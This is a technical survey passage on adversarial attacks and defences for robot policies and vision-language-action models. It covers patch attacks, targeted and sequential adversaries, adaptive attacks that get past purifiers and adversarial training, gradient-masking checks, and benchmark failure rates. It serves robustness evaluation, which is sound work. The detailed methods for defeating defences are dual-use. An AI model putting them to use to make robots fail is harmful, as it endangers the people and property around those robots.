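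A random pattern is also unusual on a table, so a plain, single-colour patch is a useful second control that measures the harm from covering part of the view. The difference in failure rates between plain and random patches shows the effect of a busy pattern, and the difference between random and optimised patches shows what the attacker gained by optimising. All three need the same positions, since moving one of the optimised patches changed FastWAM's failure rate from about 15 to 65 per cent. The evaluator should run the controls with and without the defence, in case the defence only helps with visual clutter.

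### What the attack tries to achieve

An *untargeted* attack is designed to make the action wrong in any way, while a *targeted* attack is designed to produce a particular wrong action, such as always moving left. Targeted attacks can cause more failures on a robot because they keep pushing it in the same direction, even though they seem harder to carry out.

In the Lift experiment by Chen and colleagues, whether a targeted attack (one that aims for a particular wrong action) worked better than an untargeted one depended on how often the attacker updated the perturbation. Targeting raised the failure rate from 38 to 98 per cent when the attacker recomputed the perturbation for each image, but lowered it from 20 to 6 per cent when the attacker used a single perturbation prepared in advance. An evaluator who tested only untargeted attacks would have greatly underestimated how often an attacker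 could make the policy fail.

In principle, an attacker who can change the perturbation at every step does at least as well as one who can't, because they can always repeat the same perturbation. But real attacks don't necessarily find the best sequence. A universal perturbation also takes less computation to test, because the evaluator computes it once and reuses it for every rollout. If the threat model allows changes at each step, a sensible test includes both kinds of attack.

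Some published attack scores measure a goal other than task failure. Li and colleagues scored several attacks by how often the arm stayed still for the whole rollout. On OpenVLA, ordinary PGD achieved this in 17.0 per cent of trials, and FreezeVLA, an attack designed to stop the arm, achieved it in 95.4 per cent. On π0-FAST the figures were 2.45 and 59.8 per cent. If the arm moves but drops the bowl, this measure counts the attack as unsuccessful, so PGD's low score doesn't mean that the robot completed its tasks. Reports should give the attacked failure rate beside any such score.

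An attack meant to make a robot fail its task usually optimises a proxy for failure. Kalra and colleagues maximised the training loss on recorded images, and others maximise the error in the action. The attacker can compute the gradients of both without simulating the robot, but increasing either one does not necessarily make the robot fail.

An attack that causes larger action errors may not cause more task failures. Wang and colleagues optimised patches on images from a real robot and tested them in simulation. A standard misclassification attack on the first action value produced an error equal to 26.7 per cent of the largest possible error. Their own attack, designed to maximise this error, reached 31.9 per cent but caused fewer failures on all four LIBERO suites. On LIBERO-Object, the failure rate was 33.5 per cent under their attack and 56.4 per cent under the standard one.

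A practical way to choose an attack is to generate candidates with several different losses and pick the one that makes the most rollouts fail. The evaluator should then measure that attack again from new starting states, because part of its first score may be due to luck in the rollouts used to pick it.

### Finding the worst sequence

A *greedy* attack causes the largest possible action error at each step, regardless of how that error affects later steps. Suppose an attacker can push the gripper either 3 cm to the right, which the policy usually corrects, or 1 cm to the left, where the arm hides the handle from the camera. Pushing right leads to failure 10 per cent of the time, and pushing left 60 per cent. A greedy attack pushes right because 3 cm is the larger error.

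Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, have worked out what the attacker should do instead. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models an adversary that changes what the policy observes but not the true state. The policy chooses its action from the false observation, and the next state depends on that action and the true state. The set $B(s)$ contains every observation that the adversary may substitute in state $s$. For a fixed policy, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) defines the optimal adversary as the one that minimises the policy's expected total discounted reward from every state.

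For a rollout scored as success or failure, we can write the same idea in terms of $F(s)$, the chance of eventual failure from state $s$ if the adversary plays as well as possible:

$$F(s_t) = \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s_t)} \mathbb{E}\left[F(s_{t+1}) \mid a_t = \pi(\hat{s})\right]$$

At the end of the rollout, $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The state includes the time remaining and the policy's memory. The adversary works backwards from the end, choosing the observation that leads to the next state with the highest $F$, even if the immediate action looks almost right. In the example above, $F$ is 0.1 after the large push and 0.6 after the small one, so the adversary chooses the small push.

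Nobody can compute $F$ exactly for a robot with a camera, because there are too many states and images, but a second learned policy can approximate the adversary. Zhang, Duan and colleagues trained an adversary to minimise the victim's reward over the whole episode in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025). The victim's policy stays fixed, so the adversary can treat it as part of the environment. They argue that attacks on single steps often lose their effect over time because the robot finds other actions that work nearly as well.

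Their adversary altered state measurements, not images. Even a small 84-by-84 colour image has 21,168 values, which makes learning a new perturbation at each step much harder. A tester could instead prepare a few perturbations that each push the arm in a different direction, and train the adversary only to choose between them. This would test different sequences and timings, but miss any attack that uses other perturbations.

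An evaluator usually has a simulator that scores each rollout, and can use it to train an adversary by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever the robot fails. Kalra and colleagues say that reinforcement-learning attacks do not apply to behaviour cloning because it has no reward signal and no simulator for trial and error, but an evaluator with a simulator can supply both. The adversary gets its reward only at the end of a rollout, so training it may take a great many rollouts. If the trained adversary does no better than a greedy attack, the greedy attack may be close to the strongest possible, or the adversary may need more training.

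### Adapting the attack to the defence

A *fixed attack* is optimised against the undefended policy and then reused against the defended one. It can show that a defence is useless but not that it works. Carlini and colleagues call such tests "of very limited utility". An adaptive attack treats the defence as part of the model under attack. If a purifier $g$ processes each image before the policy sees it, the attacker maximises $L(\pi(g(x+\delta)), a)$ instead of $L(\pi(x+\delta), a)$.

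When $g$ is a smooth function, such as a blur or a small neural network, the attacker can compute gradients through both parts in the usual way. With other defences, the gradient is missing, random or numerically useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an attack method for each of these cases.

If $g$ contains a step such as rounding, its gradient is zero or undefined almost everywhere. The attacker runs the real purifier to get the output, but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. A purifier is meant to leave a clean image nearly unchanged, so the simplest approximation is to pretend that it does nothing:

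$$\nabla_x L(\pi(g(x)), a) \approx \nabla_z L(\pi(z), a)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

Replacing the purifier with an approximation in the backward calculation makes the gradient slightly wrong, but many small steps can still reach a harmful perturbation. Replacing it in the forward calculation as well works much worse, because the attacker then optimises against the wrong system.

If the defence uses random noise or random crops, the gradient from one draw may point in a direction that the next draw cancels. The attacker instead averages over $N$ draws:

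$$\nabla_x \mathbb{E}_t\left[L(\pi(t(x)), a)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(\pi(t_i(x)), a)$$

Each $t_i$ is one random transformation. A diffusion policy also starts from random numbers, so the average should cover those too, even if the defence has no randomness.

The remaining case is a purifier that runs for many rounds, each using the last one's output. Gradients can vanish or explode when backpropagated through that many rounds. The attacker can sometimes avoid this by finding a smooth function $h(z)$ that produces only images the purifier would leave unchanged, then optimising $z$ instead of the pixels.

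Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obstructed gradients, and attacks using these methods defeated six of them completely and one partially. For four of the seven, accuracy under attack fell to zero. Adversarial training did not rely on obstructed gradients and kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

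Evaluators then began to run adaptive attacks routinely, but many did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen more published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A standard set of attacks is therefore a sensible place to start, but the evaluator still has to study how the particular defence works and look for its weak point.

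A perturbation optimised only on the original demonstrations may not suit the camera views that arise when the defended policy controls the robot, so the evaluator should also use images saved from that policy's own rollouts. After adversarial training, the evaluator has to optimise the attack again against the new weights, even if there is no purifier to differentiate through. Re-optimising sharply reduces the success of some defended VLAs, as the next section reports. The section on input cleaning covers adaptive attacks on compression.

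Adapting an attack to the defence can take a lot of computation, which partly explains the temptation to skip it. Forty optimisation steps with 20 random draws each require 800 runs of the model for one image. At OpenVLA's speed, that takes more than two minutes, not counting gradient calculations. Recomputing the perturbation at all 220 steps of a rollout would take over eight hours. For a large VLA, a universal perturbation adapted to the defence may be the only practical option, and it is a much better test than an elaborate attack that ignores the defence.

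### Signs of a failing attack

A defended policy may resist an attack only because the attack's optimisation got stuck. In this situation, called *gradient masking*, harmful perturbations still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking in classifiers, each of which has a counterpart for a robot.

| Warning sign for a classifier | Check on a robot |
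|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps | Compare their losses on the same saved images, then the failure rates |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | Test perturbations made for other policies on the defended one |
| An unlimited budget does not give 100 per cent success | Compare an unlimited attack with blank camera images |
| Random search finds errors that the gradient attack missed | Search at random on saved images, then run the worst perturbations in closed loop |
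| A larger budget does not increase success | Plot the failure rate against the budget |

Some of these checks need adjustment because a larger action error can cause fewer failures, as in the patch tests by Wang and colleagues. If a many-step attack causes fewer failures than a one-step attack but achieves a higher loss, its optimisation is working and its objective is probably wrong. If it also achieves a lower loss, the optimisation needs fixing. An evaluator who looks only at failure rates can't tell these two problems apart.

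In the unlimited-budget check, a classifier that sees only the attacker's image can't do better than guess, but a robot might still finish an easy task from its joint readings alone. The attacker could always blank out the cameras, so a proper attack should cause at least as many failures as blank images do. For a patch, an unlimited budget means letting it cover the whole view.

Random search is too slow to run entirely in rollouts. Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more random samples, and 100,000 rollouts at 37 seconds each would take about six weeks. Running the search on saved images makes it feasible, and only the most damaging candidates then need a closed-loop test.

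On Lift, IBC's failure rate rose only from 24 to 31 per cent under the white-box attack. Kalra and colleagues suggest that randomness in how IBC selects actions makes it more resilient, but randomness can also weaken an attack without making the policy safer. Their attack tried to make the human's action score badly against random alternatives, but the robot could still have chosen a similar action that worked just as well.

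However, perturbations made for other policies caused IBC to fail in only 21 to 23 per cent of Lift rollouts, about the same as random noise. The white-box attack was therefore the strongest of those tested, as it should be. This is some evidence that IBC is harder to attack on Lift, though an attack aimed at the action IBC finally selects would be a better test.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat passing all five checks as sufficient proof that a defence doesn't obfuscate gradients, although the checks don't cover every form of gradient obfuscation. Their warning concerns defences that inject random noise into the network, so a randomised robot defence needs an attack that averages over the noise, even if the defence passes every check.

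## Adversarial training

For a policy that learns from demonstrations, the objective of adversarial training is

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\pi_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), a_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a recorded image, $a_i$ the demonstrated action and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation $\delta_i$ that makes the action most wrong. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. Developers alternate between the two:

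1. Take a batch of recorded images and their correct actions.
2. Keep the weights fixed and attack each image, usually with the fast gradient sign method or an iterative version that takes $k$ steps of size $\varepsilon/k$.
3. Give the altered images to the policy and measure its loss against the original actions.
4. Keep the images fixed and adjust the weights to reduce this loss. Then compute new perturbations for the next batch, because the old ones may not work on the new weights.

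With $k$ attack steps, each weight update takes about $k+1$ gradient calculations instead of one.

Like the ordinary behaviour-cloning loss, this objective doesn't measure whether the robot completes its task. A policy can therefore reach a low adversarial training loss and still fail many rollouts, with or without an attack.

### Fine-tuning only the image encoder

Running this loop on all the weights of a large VLA takes a lot of compute. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) trains only the image encoder.

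The first step was an attack on the encoder, the Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA). It optimises a patch to push the encoder's vectors for the patched image away from those for the clean image, and to change how closely they match the words of the instruction. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not the language model's, and doesn't need to know what kind of robot the policy controls.

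For the defence, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, and trains the new encoder $E$ to minimise

$$\alpha\,\|E(x)-E_0(x)\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|E(x\oplus\delta)-E_0(x)\|^2$$

where $x\oplus\delta$ is the image with the patch pasted in. The first term keeps the vectors for clean images close to the ones the language model learned to use. The second pushes the encoder to produce those same vectors when a patch is present. Xu and colleagues weighted the two equally. The rest of the VLA stays unchanged, so the robot runs as fast as before.

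During training, the patch keeps changing to disrupt the encoder while the encoder learns to ignore it. Every 1,000 steps, the patch restarts from random pixels so that the encoder doesn't adapt to a single pattern. The patches in the attack tests were optimised for up to 50,000 steps, so they may have been stronger than any used in training.

If the patch covers a bowl, the second term still requires the encoder to output the vectors for a visible bowl, which it can't determine from the patched image. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could harm the encoder.

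### Errors when nobody attacks

Doubts about adversarial training for robots go back to 2021, when Lechner and colleagues studied how the loss of accuracy shows up in a robot's behaviour. They distinguish three kinds of error:

- A *transient* error affects an isolated input, although the network handles very similar inputs correctly.
- A *systematic* error affects every input, as when a car always steers slightly to the left.
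- A *conditional* error affects one kind of situation, such as driving close to a wall.

Lechner and colleagues also proved a result about where errors occur when a network is trained to behave safely in chosen regions of the input space. If training brings even the worst loss inside those regions below a threshold, but the network can't fit all the data that well, its average loss outside the regions will be at least as high as inside. They argue that the extra errors will tend to gather just outside the protected regions. In ordinary adversarial training, the regions are tiny neighbourhoods around the training images, so the errors can appear anywhere. The result doesn't apply to a network large enough to fit all the data well.

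They tested this on the mobile robot described earlier, which uses a camera to recognise gestures and a laser scanner to steer. The gesture classifier was a network pretrained on ImageNet, and they fine-tuned only its last few layers, on 1,825 photographs. The training budget in the table is the largest change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column shows the number of misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot on or off in seven test scenarios.

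| Training budget | Accuracy on attacked training images | Clean validation accuracy | Consequential mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.7% (no attack) | 98.4% | 2 |
| 1 | 52.0% | 92.8% | 2 |
| 2 | 32.5% | 71.9% | 18 |

With a budget of 1, accuracy fell by almost six points, but the number of consequential mistakes the robot made did not increase. Some misreadings are harmless, such as seeing a "start" gesture when the robot is already running. With a budget of 2, the network made mistakes in all seven scenarios, and the researchers interpret these mistakes as transient errors.

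However, that network also failed to become robust. It classified only 32.5 per cent of the attacked training images correctly, but would have scored about 45 per cent by answering "idle" every time. Its 18 mistakes show the harm an unsuccessful training run can do, and a successful one might have done less.

The laser experiment used a stricter form of training, which guarantees that the network obeys a safety rule for every scan the rule covers. The rule was never to drive forward when an object was less than 20 cm ahead. The researchers tightened the rule by applying it to a wider range of scans.

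| Scans covered by the rule | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring rays detect an object within 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| A single ray does | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| A single ray does, and the others may reach 4 m instead of 3 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The two middle networks failed only when driving forward and close to the limits of the rule. The network without a rule passed every scenario, but an altered scan could make it choose "forward" when a large object was 10 cm ahead.

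Nobody attacked the robot while it was running, so the scenarios show how much the training worsened the robot's performance in normal use, but not how many failures it would have prevented under attack.

### Larger networks and better training

In their 2022 follow-up, Lechner and colleagues asked whether larger networks and newer training methods had removed this drawback. They tested 456 models on driving, gesture recognition and laser navigation.

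The driving tests, again run without an attack, consisted of 400 simulations for each combination of network and training budget, with budgets from 0 to 8. Half the runs took place in summer and winter conditions like those in the training data, and half in autumn or at night. Adversarial training made every network drive worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn. The networks were small, with 0.44 million to 7.7 million weights.

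The gesture results were more encouraging. The researchers trained networks with up to 304 million weights and tested them on 459 new photographs, chosen to resemble real use. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. The robust accuracies below were measured under an attack with a budget of 8. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, and "ResNet" is an older kind of image network.

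| Network | Training | Robust accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, 22 million weights | Ordinary | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| ResNet152, 58 million | Budget 8 with AWP | 44.2% | 41.7% |
| ViT-Large, 304 million | Ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large, 304 million | Budget 8 | 58.0% | 47.2% |
| ViT-Large, 304 million | Budget 8 with AWP | 89.7% | 88.9% |

With AWP, the largest transformer became far more robust, and its test accuracy was only about five points below that of the best ordinary network. It was also slightly more accurate than the same transformer after ordinary training. Neither size nor AWP was enough alone. After adversarial training without AWP, the transformer's test accuracy was only 47.2 per cent. With AWP, the ResNet's two scores were about what a network would get by answering "idle" to every photograph, and such a network is no use on a robot, even though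 an attacker can't fool it.

Size may matter because a network needs many weights to fit its data smoothly. The follow-up cites a proof that fitting $n$ images of $d$ values each smoothly takes at least $nd$ weights. For about 1,800 photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, that is roughly 360 million weights, and ViT-Large was the closest to that size of the networks tested. The figure is only a rough guide, since the networks had already learned from other images.

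Lechner and colleagues still concluded that the gain in robustness from adversarial training did not justify the loss of accuracy. The large transformer is a reason to doubt that this will always be true. But Lechner and colleagues used the new photographs in place of trials on the robot. They also measured robust accuracy with a single iterative attack, and a stronger attack could have given a lower figure.

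### Patch training on OpenVLA

Xu and colleagues tested their encoder defence in closed loop, with and without patches. The table gives OpenVLA's failure rates as percentages, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. Wang and colleagues designed the other two optimised patches in 2024, one to make the action as wrong as possible and the other to push the gripper's movement in the wrong direction.

| Patch in view | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
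|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random pattern | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| EDPA | 100 | 65.8 |
| Movement patch | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| Action-error patch | 97.4 | 78.3 |

The fine-tuned policy performed almost as well with a random-pattern patch as with no patch, but all three optimised patches still caused most rollouts to fail. The action-error patch caused more failures than EDPA, the attack used in training. Testing with EDPA alone would therefore have overstated how well the defence worked.

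Without an attack, adversarial training raised the failure rate slightly on average, but the effect varied between task suites. The rate rose from 12.0 to 17.3 per cent on LIBERO-Object and fell from 26.9 to 22.8 per cent on LIBERO-Goal. A developer whose robot mostly does tasks like those in LIBERO-Object would see about 44 per cent more failures.

### Two cameras and a re-optimised patch

OpenVLA-OFT, the improved version of OpenVLA by Kim and colleagues, also takes images from a camera on the robot's wrist. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model's encoder against EDPA for 50,000 steps, then attacked each camera separately and both together. They also re-optimised the patches against the fine-tuned policy for another 50,000 steps.

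On the Long suite, fine-tuning lowered the benign success rate only slightly, from 93.2 to 92.6 per cent. The success rate with patches in both views rose from 10.0 to 85.2 per cent, but fell to 43.8 per cent when the researchers re-optimised the patches. The table gives the failure rates for both test suites in per cent.

| Suite and policy | No patch | Main camera | Wrist camera | Both | Both, re-optimised |
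|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, undefended | 2.8 | 11.2 | 38.6 | 77.8 | 77.8 |
| Goal, fine-tuned | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 14.6 |
| Long, undefended | 6.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Long, fine-tuned | 7.4 | 13.2 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 56.2 |

Fixed patches make the defence look much better than it is on long tasks. It prevents about 75 failures in every 100 rollouts with fixed patches, but 34 with re-optimised ones. On Goal, most of the benefit remains when the patches are re-optimised. Without an attack, the defended policy failed three more times in 500 rollouts on Long, which could easily be chance, as the section on trial numbers explains.

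Even the re-optimised attack was probably not the strongest possible. The researchers optimised the patch for each camera separately and then used the two together, so neither was optimised to work with the other. They also kept EDPA's objective of disrupting the encoder. An attack on the final action might expose other weaknesses, as it did in the tests by Xu and colleagues.

Patches in both views caused many more failures than the single-camera results would suggest. If the two patches had acted independently on the undefended policy, about 67 per cent of Long rollouts would have failed, but 90 per cent did. When only one view is patched, the clean camera probably helps the policy recover from the errors the patch causes. If so, some of the recovery credited to a defence in a single-camera test comes from the clean camera.

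Training can also damage how a policy combines its cameras. Zhang, Yang and colleagues cite Waseda, Kurita and Echizen (2026), who describe a failure called *view collapse* in VLAs with several cameras after adversarial training. The name suggests that the policy no longer properly uses all its views. An evaluator can check for this by running the blank-camera test before and after fine-tuning. If blanking the wrist camera caused many failures before fine-tuning and hardly any after, the policy has probably stopped using that camera. The change might not show up in its benign failure rate on easy tasks.

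### Patches that the training did not cover

An encoder that ignores one kind of patch may still be vulnerable to another. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) built Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), an attack that optimises a patch to draw *attention* to itself and away from the gripper and the object. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each part of the image influences the action. AGSD also disrupts the encoder's vectors in much the same way as EDPA.

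Their defence, SARF, has a student encoder learn from attacked images while a frozen teacher processes the clean ones. Its loss has three parts:

- *Feature anchoring* keeps the student's vector for each part of the image pointing in the same direction as the teacher's.
- *Attention matching* makes the action tokens distribute their attention over the image as they do with the teacher.
- *Geometric consistency* preserves the similarities between different parts of the image, with most weight on the parts that matter for the instruction.

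Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the two training methods on the original, single-camera OpenVLA. The table gives failure rates in per cent.

| Suite and training | No patch | EDPA | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, undefended | 20.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Goal, trained against EDPA | 22.8 | 39.6 | 97.2 |
| Goal, SARF | 21.0 | 25.4 | 27.0 |
| Long, undefended | 46.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Long, trained against EDPA | 49.0 | 72.4 | 99.0 |
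| Long, SARF | 46.6 | 54.0 | 56.8 |

Training against EDPA gave almost no protection against AGSD. On Goal, the policy trained against EDPA succeeded in 60.4 per cent of rollouts with an EDPA patch in view but only 2.8 per cent with an AGSD patch. With SARF, the success rates were 74.6 and 73.0 per cent, respectively.

SARF's advantage seems to come mainly from attention matching. Zhang, Yin and colleagues removed one part of the loss at a time on LIBERO-Spatial. The policy trained with the full loss failed 14.4 per cent of rollouts without a patch and 17.0 per cent under AGSD. Without attention matching, the failure rate under AGSD was 87.5 per cent. Without feature anchoring, the policy failed 31.6 per cent of rollouts with no patch. How much adversarial training raises the failure rate without a patch thus depends heavily on what else the network is trained to preserve.

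Across all four suites, the SARF-trained model failed 28.6 per cent of rollouts under AGSD, only five percentage points more than without a patch. The researchers re-optimised the patch against this model, which makes the result much stronger evidence than one from a fixed patch. But they used the same attack objective, and SARF specifically trains the encoder to keep attention where it was. An attacker who knew this would probably try to change the action without moving the attention. The researchers do not report re-optimising the other patches against SARF, including the action-error patch that did so much damage to the encoder trained against EDPA. They list adaptive attacks by third parties as future work. Such independent tests are needed because the same group designed both AGSD and SARF and ran the later comparison.

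The results for EDPA training also contain an unexplained discrepancy. Xu and colleagues report that their fine-tuned OpenVLA failed 73.9 per cent of Goal rollouts and 91.2 per cent of Long rollouts under EDPA. Zhang, Yang and colleagues report 39.6 and 72.4 per cent for the same method, suites and type of attack. Differences in how the patches were optimised or between training runs could explain the gap. The 34-point gap on Goal is larger than many of the differences between defences that researchers report as improvements.

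### Lighting and sensor attacks

Attackers can also interfere with the light in a scene or with the camera. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes a VLA defended against lighting attacks that still performed well on greyscale images. But on real tasks that depended on colour, it failed at least 52.5 per cent of the time with no attack, far more often than the undefended model. The defence had apparently taught the policy to ignore colour, because coloured light made colour unreliable. An evaluator who tested only tasks that can be done in greyscale would have missed this conditional error.

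The proposed remedy, ChromaGuard, is a form of adversarial training that preserves colour information. On a physical robot arm, a policy trained with ChromaGuard failed 2.5 per cent of colour-dependent tasks without an attack and 7.5 per cent with one. The physical patch trials described below do not include both rates for the defended policy.

*Phantom Menace* covers six attacks on cameras and two on microphones. The researchers simulated the physical effect of each attack on the sensor, then checked the attacks on real robots. They also developed an adversarial training defence, which they report makes VLAs more robust to these disturbances while preserving normal performance. Such training needs an accurate simulation of the sensor's output during an attack, because the policy learns from the simulated images.

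### Reusing a defence on other tasks

Many developers fine-tune a separate policy for each set of tasks, and repeating adversarial training for each policy takes a lot of compute. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried to move the defence from one policy to another. They calculated how much adversarial training had changed each weight in the first policy's encoder, then added those changes to the encoder of a policy for different tasks. This makes sense only if the two encoders have the same architecture and starting weights.

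A difference learned on LIBERO-Spatial reduced OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate on Goal from 77.8 to 12.8 per cent with fixed patches in both views, although the Goal policy had no adversarial training. On Long, the failure rate fell from 90.0 to 31.4 per cent. Much of the encoder's learned resistance to patches therefore transfers between tasks.

Averaging the differences from Spatial and Object worked less well than using the Spatial one alone. The two pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.09, so parts of them cancelled and the average was shorter than either. The researchers stretched it by a factor of about 1.35 to restore the typical length:

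$$\Delta_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\Delta_1\| + \|\Delta_2\|\right)}{\|\bar\Delta\|}\,\bar\Delta$$

Here $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the two differences and $\bar\Delta$ is their average. The result is called a Source-Norm Transferable Robustness Vector (SN-TRV). It reduced the failure rate to 4.6 per cent on Goal and 20.6 per cent on Long, compared with 3.8 and 14.8 per cent for adversarial training on those suites. With re-optimised patches, the SN-TRV failure rates were 18.8 and 53.4 per cent.

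Stretching the average too far, with a factor of 2, made the policy fail more often both with and without attacks. Benign failures reached 13.6 per cent on Goal and 23.2 per cent on Long, compared with 2.8 and 7.6 per cent for SN-TRV.

A transferred defence also keeps its weaknesses. OpenVLA failed 98.0 per cent of Goal rollouts under AGSD with a difference learned against EDPA, compared with 28.2 per cent with one learned using SARF. Transfer can also increase benign failures on the new tasks more than direct training does. For π0 on the Long suite, SN-TRV raised benign failures from 19.0 to 24.2 per cent, while direct training against EDPA raised them to 21.4 per cent. A developer who reuses a defence still has to measure failure rates with and without attack on the new tasks.

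### Trials on physical robots

The same group tested patch training on a PiPER, a small tabletop robot arm, in two sets of trials with 100 attempts per task and condition. One set tested a π0 policy that used two cameras, on four tasks with printed EDPA patches. The other used three tasks and a printed AGSD patch. The table gives average failure rates as percentages.

| Condition | EDPA trials | AGSD trials |
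|---|---|---|
| Undefended, no patch | 32.0 | 28.0 |
| Undefended, patch | 79.7 | 77.0 |
| Trained against EDPA, patch | 51.5 | 59.3 |
| SN-TRV, patch | 54.2 | not tested |
| SARF, patch | not tested | 35.0 |
| Any defence, no patch | not reported | not reported |

All three defences prevented many failures. The AGSD trials used the same patch on the undefended and defended policies, and the EDPA patches were also fixed, so patches re-optimised against the defended policies might do more damage. The EDPA training was much less effective here than in simulation with OpenVLA-OFT.

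The last row, SARF's benign failure rate, is missing, which makes the remaining failures hard to interpret. SARF's failure rate under attack was seven points above the undefended policy's benign rate. If SARF did not increase failures in normal use, the patch caused the whole seven-point difference, but if SARF raised the benign rate to 35 per cent, the patch may have caused none of it, and the owner would have a robot that fails more often even when nobody attacks it. The owner also can't work out how frequent attacks would have to be for SARF to reduce failures overall, a calculation covered in the section on failure rates.

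### Why the older and newer results differ

Lechner and colleagues found that adversarial training greatly reduced performance in normal use, whereas the patch studies report almost no reduction. The results differ partly because the threats differ. A whole-image perturbation can change every pixel, so the network has to become less sensitive to fine detail everywhere, including detail that it needs. A patch in these studies covers about 5 per cent of the image, so the encoder can learn to discount it and use the rest normally.

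The training objectives differ too. In the driving and gesture experiments, the network had to learn its task and resist the attack from the same limited data. Xu and colleagues started with a policy that could already do its tasks, and half of their loss penalises changes to the encoder's output on clean images. This kind of constraint can matter a lot, since removing feature anchoring doubled the benign failures within the SARF study.

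Model size and pretraining probably help too, but the evidence for VLAs is indirect. VLAs are thousands of times larger than the driving networks, and their encoders have learned from far more images. The large vision transformer's results also suggest that size and pretraining help. But the 2021 gesture classifier did badly despite being pretrained, perhaps because the researchers retrained only its last layers. The 2022 follow-up compared networks of different sizes on the same task, with the same attack and training objective, but the VLA studies made no such comparison.

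The small loss of benign performance in the patch studies may also reflect how little robustness the defences added. An encoder that resists EDPA but fails almost completely under AGSD has changed only a little, so less can go wrong in normal use. SARF is the best counterexample because it loses less than one point of benign performance on every suite and protects against several patches. Its result would be much more convincing if it withstood an independent group's attack with a re-optimised action-error patch.

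Finally, the benign tests in LIBERO are much easier for a defended policy to pass, because the simulated scenes closely resemble the demonstrations. In the driving study, adversarial training did the most harm in conditions missing from the training data. The colour failures in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* likewise appeared on real tasks that needed information the policy had learned to ignore. The patch studies didn't include tests like these, so their results don't contradict the earlier warning about normal use.

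To test that warning, an evaluator could run a patch-trained VLA on a physical robot with no patch in view, first in familiar scenes and then with new lighting, backgrounds and object colours. The undefended policy would do the same tasks from the same starting positions. Testing the four tasks from the EDPA trials in familiar scenes would take another 400 attempts for each defended policy.

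## Cleaning the input and detecting attacks

Input purifiers and attack detectors can protect a policy that its owner can't retrain. A purifier processes every camera image, while a detector intervenes only when an image looks suspicious. Either can also cause failures even when there is no attack.

### Compression, fewer colours and blur

JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of patterns, from a flat colour to fine checks. It rounds the strength of each pattern, usually with larger rounding steps for the finer ones. A perturbation too weak to push a value past a rounding threshold disappears. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which remove more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. In a 224-pixel-wide image of a table 70 cm across, one block covers 2.5 cm. At quality 10, a block may keep little more than its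 average colour, so the gap between a gripper and a handle can disappear from the image.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Keeping three bits reduces 256 levels to eight, each covering 32 of the original values. If the values are evenly spread, raising them all by 8 leaves three quarters in the same level but moves the rest up a level. The filter therefore removes the perturbation from most pixels and enlarges it in the others. An attacker who knows the thresholds can choose whether to raise or lower each value by 8, and so push about half of them into a different level. In a robot's camera images, coarse colours can also merge a dark object with its shadow or hide the difference between two similar bowls.

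Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. This averages out rapid changes from pixel to pixel but keeps broad shapes. It degrades thin edges most, including those the robot needs to line up a peg with a hole. All three filters typically take no more than a few milliseconds on an image this small, so they are rarely too slow to use.

Some perturbations fail even without a filter, because attackers compute them with fractional colour values that an ordinary image file can't store. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, report that converting attacked ImageNet photographs back to standard colour values alone gave 38 per cent robust accuracy. An evaluator should therefore round the colour values in attacked images to whole numbers before measuring the undefended failure rate. Otherwise, the filter's measured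 benefit will include the effect of rounding, which the camera software would have done anyway.

### Closed-loop tests of simple filters

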